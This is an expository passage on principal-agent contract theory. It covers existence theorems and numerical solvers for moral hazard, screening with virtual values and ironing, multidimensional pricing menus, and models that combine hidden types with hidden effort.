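Mathematicians usually prove that a best contract exists by taking a sequence of better and better contracts and showing that some of them converge to a contract that is at least as good. But contracts are functions, and a sequence of functions need not converge to anything useful. For example, if contract n pays 2 when the nth decimal digit of output is odd and 0 when it is even, then at most outputs the payment keeps switching between 2 and 0 as n grows.

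Early theorems excluded such sequences by restricting the contracts. Holmström (1979) bounded pay and how much it could fluctuate with output. Page (1987) also bounded pay, and assumed that every sequence of allowed contracts has a subsequence that converges, output by output, to an allowed contract. Page (1991), in *Optimal Contract Mechanisms for Principal-Agent Problems with Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, proved existence with a continuum of private types and risk aversion on both sides. Kadan and colleagues object that a contract outside the allowed set might be better, and that there is no economic reason why the principal couldn't offer it.

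A 2017 theorem by Kadan and colleagues needs no restriction of this kind beyond measurability. It allows lotteries, so a contract may specify a random payment for a given output. The contracts that depend on the nth digit then have a limit, which is a coin flip between 0 and 2 at every output. The proof uses the joint distribution of output and pay rather than the payment at each output. If expected costs stay bounded, very large payments must be rare, which guarantees a convergent subsequence.

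It remains to show that the limit is a good contract. Consider contracts that pay n with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise. Each costs 1 on average, but their limit as n grows pays nothing. A sudden drop in cost at the limit benefits the principal, but a sudden drop in the agent's utility could destroy the incentives. Kadan and colleagues therefore assume that utility becomes negligible relative to pay as pay grows. If utility is √w, the chance of winning n is worth 1/√n to the agent, which falls gradually to zero, so there is no sudden drop at the limit. To a risk-neutral agent, the chance is worth 1 for every n but the limit is worth 0, and this drop causes the problem with the enormous bonus.

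Their other main assumptions are that the agent's utility and the principal's losses have lower bounds, which excludes Mirrlees's example, and that the evidence about effort does not change abruptly. For example, suppose an agent enjoys effort, with utility equal to effort plus pay, and can choose any effort up to 2. The principal observes effort exactly when it is below 1 and otherwise learns only that it is at least 1. If the principal pays 1.01 for an effort of 0.99 and nothing for anything else, the agent gets the same utility from an effort of 0.99 as from an effort of 2. Similar contracts can induce any effort below 1, but none can induce an effort of exactly 1, because the principal can't tell it from 2. A principal who wanted effort as close to 1 as possible would therefore have no best contract.

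When some outputs are impossible under the intended action, the theorem also needs a worst payment that the principal can impose if one of them occurs. The theorem doesn't need the MLRP, one-dimensional effort or a valid first-order approach, and it covers private types as well as hidden actions. *Randomisation with moral hazard* (Kršek and Possamaï, 2023) also uses randomization to establish existence.

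Lotteries are sometimes part of the best contract. In an example from Kadan and colleagues, the only reward is a promotion, which is worth v to the agent, with v at most 1/2. The agent chooses effort a, which equals the probability of success and costs the agent a²/2. Success is worth 1 to the principal. If the principal promotes a successful agent with probability π, the agent chooses effort πv. If a promotion costs the principal 1, expected profit is vπ(1 − π), which is zero if the principal promotes after every success, so the best policy is to promote a successful agent with probability 1/2.

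A lottery can also separate types. Suppose the principal wants a risk-neutral type to join and a risk-averse type, with utility √w, to stay out, and the output of those who join doesn't distinguish them. The risk-neutral type needs an expected payment of 1. If the principal offers a certain payment of 1, it must also pay the risk-averse type 1 to stay out. Kadan and colleagues show that the principal can pay less by offering a coin flip between 0 and 2 instead. The coin flip gives the risk-averse type an expected utility of only 0.71, so that type stays out for a payment of 1/2.

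The principal does not need lotteries in the standard model with no private types, where the agent is risk-averse, pay is divisible and the cost of effort enters utility separately from pay. Replacing a random payment with the certain payment that gives the agent the same expected utility leaves every incentive unchanged and costs less. Randomization is then used only in the proof, and the best contract is an ordinary wage schedule.

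### Adding the deviations that matter

Azevedo and Wolff's fast solver starts from the first-order approach. It requires formulas for utility, effort cost and the density of output, and an intended effort a₀. It first finds the cheapest contract that satisfies the local condition, then searches for the agent's best deviation under that contract. If the deviation gains the agent more than a small tolerance, the solver adds a constraint against it and starts again from the previous solution. With deviations â₁, â₂, … on the list, the wage formula becomes

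1/u′(w₀ + w(y)) = λ + μ · fₐ(y|a₀)/f(y|a₀) + Σᵢ μᵢ [1 − f(y|âᵢ)/f(y|a₀)],

again with a wage of zero where this would require a negative one. Each new bracket raises pay at outputs that are more likely under a₀ than under the deviation. In the running example, with an intended effort of 100 and a deviation to zero, the bracket is 1 − exp(−0.04(y − 50)). It is strongly negative at low outputs, crosses zero at 50 and is nearly flat above 150. The option-like wage therefore becomes curved, as it visibly does in Azevedo and Wolff's plot for a reservation wage of −$1,000.

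The solver only has to find λ, μ and one multiplier for each deviation on the list, however many deviations are possible. This makes it fast, at 3 to 14 milliseconds per run in Azevedo and Wolff's benchmarks, and it often stops after the first round because the first-order approach was already valid. As with the first-order approach, the contract is optimal if the agent has no better deviation, provided the solver has found the true optimum for its list. Azevedo and Wolff warn that the search for multipliers can stop at a local optimum and that the rule for adding deviations can also get stuck.

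The fallback is a slower solver that puts both outputs and actions on grids. Its unknowns are the agent's utilities at each output. The expected wage is convex in these utilities and every incentive constraint is linear, so a standard convex solver finds the global optimum of the discretized problem. This takes 230 to 240 milliseconds. How close that optimum is to the best contract for the continuous problem depends on the grid.

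In a comparison with 201 outputs and 200 actions, the two solvers reached practically the same expected wage and the same contract in the middle of the distribution. In the tails, the convex solver's wages were erratic because a payment for a very rare output hardly changes the expected cost. These erratic wages hardly affect the cost estimate, but they make the plotted contract a poor guide to how the principal should pay for extreme outputs.

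Older grid methods were much slower. One of them turns the problem into a linear program by also putting pay on a grid, but it needs a variable for every combination of action, output and pay level. In 2004, Edward Simpson Prescott reported a solution time of 51 minutes for 100 actions and 50 outputs. A 2007 study of executive pay by Armstrong, Larcker and Su used a more compact formulation and needed several hours per solution for 101 actions and 501 outputs. Azevedo and Wolff's fast solver takes 93 to 356 milliseconds for similar problems with normally distributed output. They acknowledge that twenty years of better hardware explains part of the difference, though it hardly explains all of it.

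### Methods that aim for a global guarantee

Mirrlees had already proposed adding constraints against particular deviations, but gave no general way to find the right ones. Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, turn the choice into an optimization problem. In the original problem the principal writes a contract that has to withstand every deviation. Ke and Ryan reverse the order. For each intended effort a, they look for the single alternative â that hurts the principal most when the principal can tailor the contract to it:

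max over a, min over â, max over contracts w, of the principal's payoff V(w, a).

The contract only has to deter â and give the agent a utility of at least b. Deterring one known alternative is easier than deterring all of them, so the solution can't be worse for the principal than the true optimum. Ke and Ryan prove that under the MLRP the two are equal if b is the utility the agent gets at the true optimum. When the optimal wage is above the minimum wage everywhere, b is the reservation utility. Otherwise, their procedure has to search for b.

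They work through a case in which the first-order approach fails badly. Output is exponentially distributed with a mean equal to the agent's effort a, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent's utility from a wage w is 2√w, and the disutility of effort is 1 − (a − 1/2)². The reservation utility is 0 and the minimum wage is 1/16. Marginal disutility is zero at a = 0.5, so a flat wage of 1/4 satisfies the first-order condition there, with a predicted profit of 0.25. But an agent on a flat wage chooses a = 0.1, where disutility is lowest, and the principal loses 0.15.

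When the intended effort is 0.5, deterring an alternative effort â raises the expected wage from 1/4 to 1/4 + t(1/4 − t)/4, where t = (1/2 − â)². This wage is highest at t = 1/8, so the most expensive alternative to deter is an effort of about 0.146, not the lowest possible effort. The contract that deters it pays about 0.12 at zero output and rises towards 0.32 as output increases, for an expected wage of about 0.254. Profit is 0.246, and the agent is indifferent between efforts of 0.5 and 0.146.

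The guarantee is global, but the method assumes that an optimal contract exists. Ke and Ryan rely on the theorem of Kadan and colleagues to establish existence. Their example also depends heavily on the square-root utility, which keeps the algebra short. Azevedo and Wolff think the method works well in special cases of this kind.

In 2015, Philipp Renner and Karl Schmedders proposed approximating the agent's expected utility, as a function of effort, by a ratio of polynomials. A polynomial in one variable is nonnegative on an interval exactly when it has a certain form built from sums of squares, and finitely many conditions on its coefficients describe that form. The infinitely many comparisons between efforts can therefore be replaced by finitely many constraints, which makes the problem a finite nonlinear program. The method can give global guarantees for the approximated problem, but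 the principal has to know the model well enough to construct a good approximation. Renner and Schmedders applied it to executive pay with log-normal output, restricting the contract to a fixed payment, shares and options. Azevedo and Wolff, who had access to their code, estimate that solving the nonlinear program takes about 100 seconds.

### Learning the profit function with a neural network

The discontinuous networks that Wang, Dütting, Ivanov and colleagues introduced in 2023 require much less prior knowledge. They train on examples of contracts and the profit each earned, without formulas for costs or probabilities. An ordinary network built from rectified linear units divides the space of contracts into regions and is affine in each, but its output must be continuous across the borders. Wang and colleagues add a constant that depends on the region, so the learned profit function can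 jump where the agent changes action. They then find the best contract in each region, by linear programming or a gradient-based method, and keep the best overall.

In experiments, this method found nearly optimal contracts from fairly small samples, but it has no guarantee of doing so. The best contract lies on a border, so a small error in the border's learned position can cost the principal the full jump in profit. The design also suits a finite list of actions better than continuous effort. With continuous effort, profit is usually curved, and the network has to approximate the curve with many flat pieces, possibly with small jumps between them that the true function does not have.

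## Private types on an interval: screening and optimal prices

The difficulties so far came from effort that the principal can't observe. When only the agent's type is hidden, economists call the problem screening, and a continuum of types often makes it easier. In the standard example, the principal is a seller and the agent is a buyer whose tastes are private, so money now flows from the agent to the principal.

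A buyer of type θ who gets quality q and pays t has utility θq − t, and can get zero by not buying. Types fill an interval, with distribution function F and density f. The seller offers a menu with quality q(θ) and price t(θ) intended for type θ. Let U(θ) = θq(θ) − t(θ) be the buyer's rent, the gain over not buying.

### From truthful choice to virtual surplus

There is one incentive constraint for every pair of types. Take a type θ and a lower type θ′. Type θ values each unit of quality at θ − θ′ more, so by choosing the item intended for θ′ it would get U(θ′) + (θ − θ′)q(θ′). Its own item must be at least as good. The same comparison for type θ′ gives an upper bound, and together they say

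(θ − θ′)q(θ′) ≤ U(θ) − U(θ′) ≤ (θ − θ′)q(θ).

The outer terms show that quality can never fall as the type rises. Letting θ′ approach θ shows that the slope of U is q(θ), which gives the envelope formula:

U(θ) = U(θ₀) + ∫ q(s) ds, integrated from the lowest type θ₀ up to θ.

Once the seller has chosen the qualities, the rents and prices follow, apart from one constant.

These two conditions are also sufficient. If quality never falls as θ rises and U follows the formula, then for θ > θ′, U(θ) − U(θ′) is the integral of q between the two types. Every quality in that integral is at least q(θ′), so the difference is at least (θ − θ′)q(θ′), and type θ has no reason to choose the item for θ′. The same argument covers θ < θ′. For hidden effort, the zero-derivative condition was not sufficient in general. Here the utility from any fixed item is a straight line in θ, and U is the upper envelope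 of these lines, so it is convex whatever the seller offers. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, gives a more general requirement called single crossing, which says that higher types will always pay more than lower types for the next unit.

The seller's profit from type θ is the surplus θq − C(q), where C(q) is the cost of production, minus the rent. The lowest type's rent should be zero, since otherwise the seller could raise all prices a little. By the envelope formula, quality sold to type θ adds to the rent of every higher type, and these make up a share 1 − F(θ) of buyers. Integration by parts therefore turns expected rent into ∫ q(θ)(1 − F(θ)) dθ, and expected profit becomes

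∫ [φ(θ)q(θ) − C(q(θ))] f(θ) dθ, where φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

The bracketed term is the virtual surplus, and φ(θ) is the virtual value. Prices no longer appear, so the seller can maximize the virtual surplus for each type separately. If φ is increasing, the resulting qualities rise with the type and the menu satisfies every incentive constraint.

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, interpret φ as marginal revenue. An extra unit of quality for buyers with types between θ and θ + dθ brings in θ from each of them, but the seller must then charge every higher type dθ less. This costs the seller (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) per buyer who receives the extra unit.

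### A single price and a product line

Suppose first that the good is indivisible and costs nothing to produce. Then q is the probability that the buyer gets it, and θ is the buyer's value, which is uniform on [0, 1]. The virtual value is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1. The seller should therefore sell to exactly the buyers with values above 1/2. A posted price of 1/2 does this. Expected revenue is ∫ (2θ − 1) dθ from 1/2 to 1, which equals 1/4.

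Maximizing p(1 − p) gives the same price with less work, but the longer calculation also shows that no menu, even one that includes lotteries over the good, earns the seller more than 1/4. Of the average value of 1/2, the seller gets 1/4, buyers keep 1/8, and the remaining 1/8 is lost because buyers with values below the price don't buy. A seller who doesn't know the distribution would have to learn the price from sales, which a later section covers.

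Revenue has no jumps in this example because, with a continuum of types, a small price increase loses only a few buyers. If the only possible values were 0, 1/2 and 1, each equally likely, raising the price from 0.50 to 0.51 would lose every buyer with value 1/2 and cut revenue from 1/3 to 0.17.

In the second example, which follows Mussa and Rosen, the seller can vary quality at a cost of q²/2, and θ is again uniform on [0, 1]. The virtual surplus is (2θ − 1)q − q²/2, so the best quality is q(θ) = max(0, 2θ − 1). For types above 1/2, the envelope formula gives a rent of (θ − 1/2)². The price is then θq − U = θ² − 1/4, or, in terms of quality,

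t = (q² + 2q)/4.

The marginal price of quality is (q + 1)/2, and a buyer who sets this equal to θ chooses exactly 2θ − 1.

| type | efficient quality | quality bought | price | rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Only the highest type gets the efficient quality. Mussa and Rosen explain why the seller offers the other types less. Reducing one type's quality slightly below the efficient level barely lowers surplus, because surplus is flat at its peak. But it makes that item less attractive to higher types, so the seller can charge them more, and this gain is proportional to the reduction in quality.

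Expected profit is 1/12. A seller who could see each buyer's type would supply quality θ and collect the whole surplus of θ²/2, which averages 1/6. Half of the difference goes to buyers as rent, and the other half is lost because the seller supplies lower quality and makes fewer sales. Selling only quality 2/3 at a price of 4/9 earns 2/27, which is 8/9 of the profit from the full product line.

### Ironing

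The type-by-type solution fails if the virtual value falls somewhere, which happens where the density of types drops steeply. Suppose the density is 3/2 for types below 1/2 and 1/2 for types above it. The virtual value is then 2θ − 2/3 in the lower half and 2θ − 1 in the upper half, so it drops from 1/3 to 0 at 1/2. With the same cost as before, the type-by-type solution would give buyers just below 1/2 a quality of 1/3 and buyers just above it almost nothing, but no prices can make them choose that way.

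The remedy, called ironing, is to sell the same quality to every type in an interval around the drop. The seller chooses the interval so that the average virtual value inside it equals the marginal cost of that quality. In the example, all types from about 0.439 to 0.606 get a quality of 0.211, and all other types get the same quality as in the original solution. Selling one quality to different types is called bunching. Mussa and Rosen used the method in 1978, and Roger Myerson described it for auctions in 1981.

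Tokarski (2024), in *Ironing Without Concavification*, shows that when virtual values are quasi-concave, the seller only needs to truncate the type-by-type solution. Here the seller caps quality at 0.211 for types below the midpoint and raises it to at least 0.211 for types above. Ironing does not always work, even when each piece of private information is a single number. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) gives an example in which information arrives in two stages, the type-by-type solution cannot be implemented, and no ironing method applies. The best mechanism in that example is a nonrefundable posted price.

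### Two characteristics and no natural order

Now let the product have two attributes, such as a car's speed and comfort, which the buyer values at θ₁ and θ₂ per unit. Utility is θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ − t. Type (2, 1) will pay more than type (1, 2) for extra speed and less for extra comfort, so neither is the higher type.

Rochet proved in 1987 that buyers still choose truthfully exactly when U is a convex function of the type and the two qualities are its partial derivatives. *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening* (Rochet and Choné, 1998) gives two reasons why the seller can no longer derive rents from qualities so easily. First, two arbitrary quality functions are usually not the partial derivatives of any single function. Second, even when they are, infinitely many paths lead from the types without rent to any given type. Each path assigns the rent to the qualities along it differently,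 so there is no single formula for virtual value.

The problem arises even with a few types. Type (2, 2) could get U(1, 2) + q₁(1, 2) by choosing the item for (1, 2), or U(2, 1) + q₂(2, 1) by choosing the item for (2, 1). The seller must give it at least the larger of these payoffs, but which is larger depends on the qualities the seller is still choosing. With a single characteristic, a type's best alternative to its own item is always the item for the next type down.

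Rochet represents the binding constraints as a tree rooted at the option of not buying. With one characteristic the tree has a single branch, but with several its shape depends on the menu. Virtual values still work if the seller can tell in advance which constraints will bind, as in some symmetric examples that Mark Armstrong solved in 1996. Rochet also reproduces a 2023 computation with 25 types on a square grid from 1 to 2. Among high types, only constraints between neighbours bind. Among lower types, sideways constraints bind too, for example between (1, 1.5) and (1.25, 1), and near the lowest corner so do constraints between types far apart. Checking only small deviations is therefore not enough in general.

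### Exclusion and bunching

With one characteristic, the seller may want to serve everyone. For example, if θ is uniform between 2 and 3 and quality costs q²/2, the virtual value is 2θ − 3, which is at least 1, so every type buys. Armstrong showed that with several characteristics the seller typically turns some buyers away. If only the lowest type had zero rent, raising all prices by a small amount ε would bring the seller a gain proportional to ε. The seller would lose only buyers near the lowest corner, and with m characteristics Rochet puts that loss at the order of εᵐ. When m is at least 2, the loss is much smaller than the gain, so raising prices would increase profit.

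But the excluded group can be tiny. O'Brien (2026), in *Monopolist nonlinear pricing in a seller's market*, proves that the share of buyers excluded goes to zero as demand rises uniformly. Rochet and Choné's condition for the excluded region implies that the seller excludes about 0.5% of buyers if both values are uniform between 5 and 6, and about 0.12% if they are uniform between 10 and 11.

Bunching is harder to avoid with several characteristics than with one, where a well-behaved distribution rules it out. Since utility is linear in the type, any item that attracts the midpoint between two types also attracts at least one of the two. The excluded types must therefore form a convex set. If the seller's problem on a square of types is solved without this constraint, the excluded set is not convex. The seller would like to serve types in the middle of the low corner while excluding types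 on either side of them, and no menu can do that. Instead, the seller gives a whole line of types the same item. Rochet and Choné generalized ironing to these cases with a method they call sweeping, which requires the effects of a small change in price or quality on profit to cancel out over each bunch.

They also proposed a solution for types uniform on a square. It excludes the types in a triangle at the low corner and gives each of the highest types its own product. In a band between these two regions, buyers with the same sum θ₁ + θ₂ buy the same product, which has equal amounts of both attributes. Ivar Ekeland and Santiago Moreno-Bromberg found numerically in 2010 that this solution could not be quite right, and McCann and Zhang (2023), in *Comment on "Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening"*, proved that it is self-contradictory.

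McCann, Rankin and Zhang (2024), in *The monopolist's free boundary problem in the plane*, describe what replaces it. Two more regions lie between the band and the tailored products. In these regions, buyers share products along line segments that start at the left or lower edge of the square, and the direction changes gradually from one segment to the next. The pattern depends on the strength of demand, measured by a when both values run from a to a + 1. At a = 0, the only bunch is the excluded group. For small positive a, the two new regions appear without the band, and by a ≈ 4.1 the band is present too. McCann and colleagues suggest that when demand is weak, the seller serves fewer buyers but caters more closely to their tastes.

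This description assumes that the solution is smooth up to the edge of the square. An October 2026 revision withdraws an earlier proof of that assumption after O'Brien found a gap in it. According to the revision, the corresponding claim is false for some triangles, but McCann and colleagues still expect it to hold for squares. The simplest two-dimensional version of the Mussa and Rosen problem therefore still lacks a complete proof 28 years after Rochet and Choné, whereas the one-dimensional version takes a few lines.

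### Infinite menus and what they are worth

A long menu is expected in the quality example because efficient quality varies with the type. With one good and free production, a single price was best. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, show how much a second good changes this. In their example, production is free and the buyer's values x and y for the two goods are independent, each with density 2(1 − x) on [0, 1].

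The best menu offers both goods together for about 0.5535. It also offers a continuum of lotteries for buyers who place very little value on one good. A buyer with x below about 0.062 and y high enough gets good 2 for certain and good 1 with probability 2/(4 − 5x)². The menu includes the same offers with the goods swapped. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that every optimal menu in this example has uncountably many items.

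Without virtual values, proving that a menu is optimal requires another method. One approach is to write revenue as a weighted sum of all types' rents, with positive weights on some types and negative weights on others. The dual problem is to rearrange the weights in certain permitted ways and then move the positive weight onto the negative weight at the lowest transport cost. If the cost of a transport plan equals a menu's revenue, no other menu can raise more.

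The lotteries barely differ. The chance of getting good 1 ranges from 12.5% to 14.7%, and the price from 0.500 to 0.501. About 6% of buyers choose a lottery. The expected revenue from the optimal menu is also very close to that from selling only the bundle at its best price.

| menu | expected revenue |
| --- | --- |
| each good separately at 1/3 | 0.2963 |
| both goods together at about 0.548 | 0.3309 |
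| optimal infinite menu | 0.3311 |

Bundling raises revenue by about 12%, and the infinitely many lotteries add another 0.06%.

Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia (2026), in *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing*, prove that examples like this are typical, because with two or more attributes optimal menus are infinite for generic distributions of types, even if costs and utility are linear. Their intuition starts with adding a product of half the quality at slightly less than half the price. To a buyer with linear utility, this is equivalent to a coin flip between a small discount and a small markup on the original, and random prices can't raise revenue. Such a degraded version is all the seller can add when there is one attribute, but with two the seller can replace it with a continuous range of versions that mix the attributes differently. The types who buy these versions form a region with curved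 edges, which a finite menu can only approximate with straight ones. Close to any given distribution, there are others for which the curved edges bring in strictly more revenue.

"Generic" is a topological term here, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much a seller loses by offering a short menu. Lahr and colleagues also show that when each item costs the seller something to offer, the best menu is finite but grows without bound as that cost falls. They point to Amazon's cloud computing service, which offered one type of machine in 2006 and now lists 1,366 in a single region. That growth fits the theory, though some of it would have happened anyway because customers need different machines.

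In other cases, a short menu can lose far more. Lahr and colleagues cite constructions by Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan in which menus of any fixed size earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the maximum revenue. In such constructions, the buyer's values for different goods must depend on one another. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that when the values are independent, the better of selling each good separately and selling all of them as one bundle earns at least a constant share of the maximum, however many goods there are.

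Some restrictions recover part of the simplicity of the one-dimensional case. *Multi-to-one dimensional and semi-discrete screening* (2025) keeps several private characteristics but lets products differ in only one dimension. The seller can then group buyers who choose the same product and treat them almost as a single type. Under a condition called nestedness, the seller can find the solution analytically or with simple numerical methods. *Searchable Menus* (2026) instead restricts the menu to items that can be ordered so that any item a buyer prefers to its neighbours is that buyer's favourite overall. Comparing neighbours is then enough for every type, as with a single characteristic, but the seller gives up some outcomes that an unrestricted menu could achieve.

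## Private types and hidden effort together

In the quality example, a buyer received exactly the quality they chose from the menu. A principal who hires an agent has less control, because the agent's choice of contract doesn't commit them to any particular effort. An agent can take the contract meant for another type and work harder or less hard than that type would. Chade and Swinkels (2021), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, call this a double deviation.

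Suppose an agent who reports type θ gets a contract with payments tⱼ(θ) and a recommendation to take action x(θ). Roger Myerson proved in 1982 that the principal loses nothing by considering only menus under which the agent reports truthfully and follows the recommendation. Write Tₖ(θ′) = Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ(θ′) for the expected payment from reporting θ′ and taking action k, and c(k, θ) for type θ's cost of that action. The menu is incentive compatible if

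Tₓ₍θ₎(θ) − c(x(θ), θ) ≥ Tₖ(θ′) − c(k, θ) for all types θ and θ′ and every action k.

When θ′ = θ, these are the usual constraints on hidden effort. When k = x(θ′), they are the screening constraints, under which an agent who imitates another type also takes that type's action. The remaining constraints cover double deviations, in which the agent imitates another type but takes a different action from that type's.

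Double deviations also make it harder to tell which constraints will bind. Gottlieb and Moreira (2011), in *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, study agents with two effort levels and private success probabilities. An agent who shirks can pass for a type that gets the same results from hard work, even if the two types are far apart, so comparing only neighbouring types is not enough.

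### A private cost per unit of effort

Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2021), in *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort*, study perhaps the simplest model with both private types and hidden effort. Action a takes cₐ units of effort and costs an agent of type θ θ·cₐ. Each action's reward probabilities are the same for all types. Both parties are risk-neutral, and the agent has limited liability. Their example has four actions and two equally likely types, θ = 1 and θ = 4.

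| action | effort | reward 0 | reward 10 | reward 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| medium | 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| heavy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One menu offers type 1 a payment of 14 for the top outcome only, and type 4 a payment of 4 for the middle outcome only. Type 1 chooses heavy effort and type 4 light effort, so the principal earns 16 from type 1 and 6 from type 4, or 11 on average. No other menu of fixed payments does better. The best single contract pays 4 for the middle outcome and 8 for the top one, and earns the principal 10. The best linear contract, with a share of 40%, earns the principal 9.

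As in pure screening, types with lower costs must do at least as much work as types with higher costs. If the principal could observe the action, any assignment with this property would be implementable, meaning that some payments would make it incentive compatible. When effort is hidden, some of these assignments are not implementable.

Suppose the principal wants medium effort from both types. Medium effort takes two more units than light effort and raises the chance of the top outcome by half, so the top payment must exceed the middle one by at least 4θ. That is 4 for type 1 and 16 for type 4. Middle and top payments of 10 and 14 work for type 1 alone, and payments of 4 and 20 work for type 4 alone. Both contracts pay an average of 12 for medium effort. If the averages differed, one type would claim to be the other. The table gives type 1's payoff.

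| type 1 takes | light effort | medium effort | heavy effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| its own contract (10 or 14) | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| type 4's contract (4 or 20) | 3 | 9 | 10 |

Type 1 gains nothing by only lying about its type or only changing its effort, but it gains 1 by doing both. Changing the payments doesn't remove the incentive to do both, because type 4's contract must have a gap of at least 16. Its top payment is therefore at least 8 above the average, while heavy effort costs type 1 only 7 more than medium effort.

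The principal would like to pay type 4 for medium effort and nothing for heavy effort, but both actions can produce the top outcome. This difficulty disappears if the actions' outcome distributions are linearly independent and payments can be negative, because the principal can then set each action's expected payment freely. Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* that under these two conditions a single contract is as good as any menu and is easy to compute.

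### Which assignments are implementable

Alon and colleagues give an exact test for whether payments can implement an assignment. In the example, if type 1 always chose heavy effort, type 4 always chose light effort, and each flipped a coin to decide which type to report, the middle and top outcomes would be equally likely whichever type was reported, just as they are under medium effort. Total expected pay would therefore be the same as if both types had obeyed, but their combined cost would be 10 + 4 = 14 instead of 3 + 12 = 15. At least one type would gain by deviating, so no payments can implement the assignment.

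In general, a plan gives each type θ weights λ(θ, θ′, k) ≥ 0, which add up to 1, for reporting θ′ and taking action k. An assignment is implementable exactly when no plan satisfies both

Σ λ(θ′, θ, k) qₖⱼ ≥ qₓ₍θ₎ⱼ for every reported type θ and outcome j (summing over θ′ and k), and

Σ λ(θ, θ′, k) θcₖ < Σ θcₓ₍θ₎ (summing the left side over θ, θ′ and k, and the right side over θ).

The first condition is that the plan reproduces the outcomes of obedient agents, and the second is that it costs less. The result reduces to Hermalin and Katz's condition when there is only one type, and to the rule that types with lower costs do more work when actions are observable. The proof uses linear programming duality, so a computer can quickly check a given assignment and find the cheapest payments for it.

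A continuum of types adds little to this test. With finitely many actions, any implementable assignment divides the interval of types into a few pieces, each with one action. For a fixed contract and action, the agent's payoff is linear in θ, so if the intended choice is best at both ends of a piece, it is best everywhere in between. The principal only needs to check the types at the borders, each of which must be indifferent between the choices on either side.

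Finding the best assignment is harder than checking one, but when there are few actions, ordering the types by cost leaves far fewer assignments to check. Of the 59,049 ways to assign three actions to ten types, only 66 give lower-cost types at least as much work as higher-cost types. For any fixed number of actions, the number of such assignments grows polynomially with the number of types, so the principal can check them all.

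### When half the reward is the best offer

Alon and colleagues also solve the case in which types are uniform on an interval from 0 to θ̄ and every costly action costs type θ̄ more than its expected reward. As in pure screening, the principal's expected profit is the expected virtual surplus minus the rent of the worst type, which is now the one with the highest cost. The virtual surplus is Rₐ − φ(θ)cₐ, where

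φ(θ) = θ + G(θ)/g(θ)

is the virtual cost and G and g are the distribution function and density of types. For uniform types φ(θ) = 2θ, so the principal wants each type to maximize Rₐ − 2θcₐ. A linear contract with a share of 1/2 achieves this. The agent then maximizes Rₐ/2 − θcₐ, which is exactly half of the virtual surplus, and the highest-cost type does nothing and gets no rent. No menu, however long, can earn more than this single linear contract.

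*Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) argues more generally that linear contracts do well when the agent's cost is uncertain enough. A simple guarantee of this kind follows from the same calculation. Let W(θ) be the highest welfare available from type θ. If the agent gets half of the reward, type θ takes the action that would be efficient for type 2θ, and the principal keeps the other half, which is at least W(2θ)/2. If types start at θ = 0 and their density never rises with θ, the average of W(2θ) is at least half the average of W(θ). The linear contract therefore earns at least a quarter of all available welfare, and so at least a quarter of what any menu could earn.

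This bound does not depend on the number of actions, unlike the bound for a known type. The bad examples for a known type set the costs of the actions so that the agent switches actions only at expensive shares. When costs are spread out across types, the same share induces different actions from different types, and no single set of actions can be that unfavourable for all of them. The guarantee weakens as types concentrate around one value.

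### Splitting the problem in two

Economists usually study continuous effort and risk-averse agents, and look for conditions under which the problems of private types and hidden effort can be separated. Chade and Swinkels propose a method called decoupling. In their model, a higher type θ means greater ability, which lowers both the cost of effort c(a, θ) and its marginal cost.

The principal first ignores screening and uses the first-order approach to find the cheapest wage schedule for each type, effort and level of utility. This gives a cost function C(a, u, θ). The second step is a screening problem in which C replaces the production cost. The principal chooses an effort α(θ) for each type, and the envelope formula

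S(θ) = ū − ∫ c_θ(α(s), s) ds, integrated from the lowest type up to θ,

determines the agent's utility, where ū is the reservation utility and c_θ is the derivative of cost with respect to ability. Finally, each type gets the wage schedule from the first step that matches its effort and utility.

These steps do not rule out double deviations, so the resulting menu may not be incentive compatible. Chade and Swinkels show that it is incentive compatible if more able agents face a higher marginal cost of effort at their recommended efforts. Ability lowers marginal cost and effort raises it, so this condition holds only if recommended effort rises fast enough with ability.

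For example, suppose a task either succeeds or fails. Let a be the probability of success and a²/(2θ) the cost of effort. If success gives the agent D more utility than failure, type θ chooses a = θD. Its expected utility is then θD²/2 plus the utility from the wage after failure. This is linear in θ with slope D²/2, which plays the role that quality played for the buyer and so must not fall as θ rises. Recommended effort θD therefore has to rise at least in proportion to ability, whereas in pure screening it only has to be nondecreasing.

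The general proof compares two ways of getting paid for the same extra effort. Suppose an agent reports type θ′ and works harder than recommended for that type. Expected utility from wages is concave in effort, so the marginal return to this extra effort is at most type θ′'s marginal cost at its recommended effort. The agent could instead report the higher type for which the harder work is recommended. As the reported type rises to that level, the marginal return equals the marginal cost of increasingly able types at their recommended efforts, and the condition ensures that this cost rises. Reporting the higher type therefore pays more, but the envelope formula already deters this ordinary screening deviation. A similar argument covers agents who work less than recommended.

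When the outcome probabilities are linear in effort, the condition is also necessary, so the principal can add it to the screening problem and iron where it binds. Chade and Swinkels also prove that decoupling works under general conditions when the agent's outside option is good enough, the same circumstance that helps the first-order approach. They warn against assuming without checking that decoupling works.

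The published version, by Swinkels, Chade and Castro-Pires (2024), includes an algorithm for computing the menu and testing it. According to the online appendix, the algorithm uses a grid of 101 types. It starts with a guess for the most able type's utility, works down to the least able type, and adjusts the guess until that type gets exactly the reservation utility. Checking the condition then only requires comparing marginal costs along the grid.

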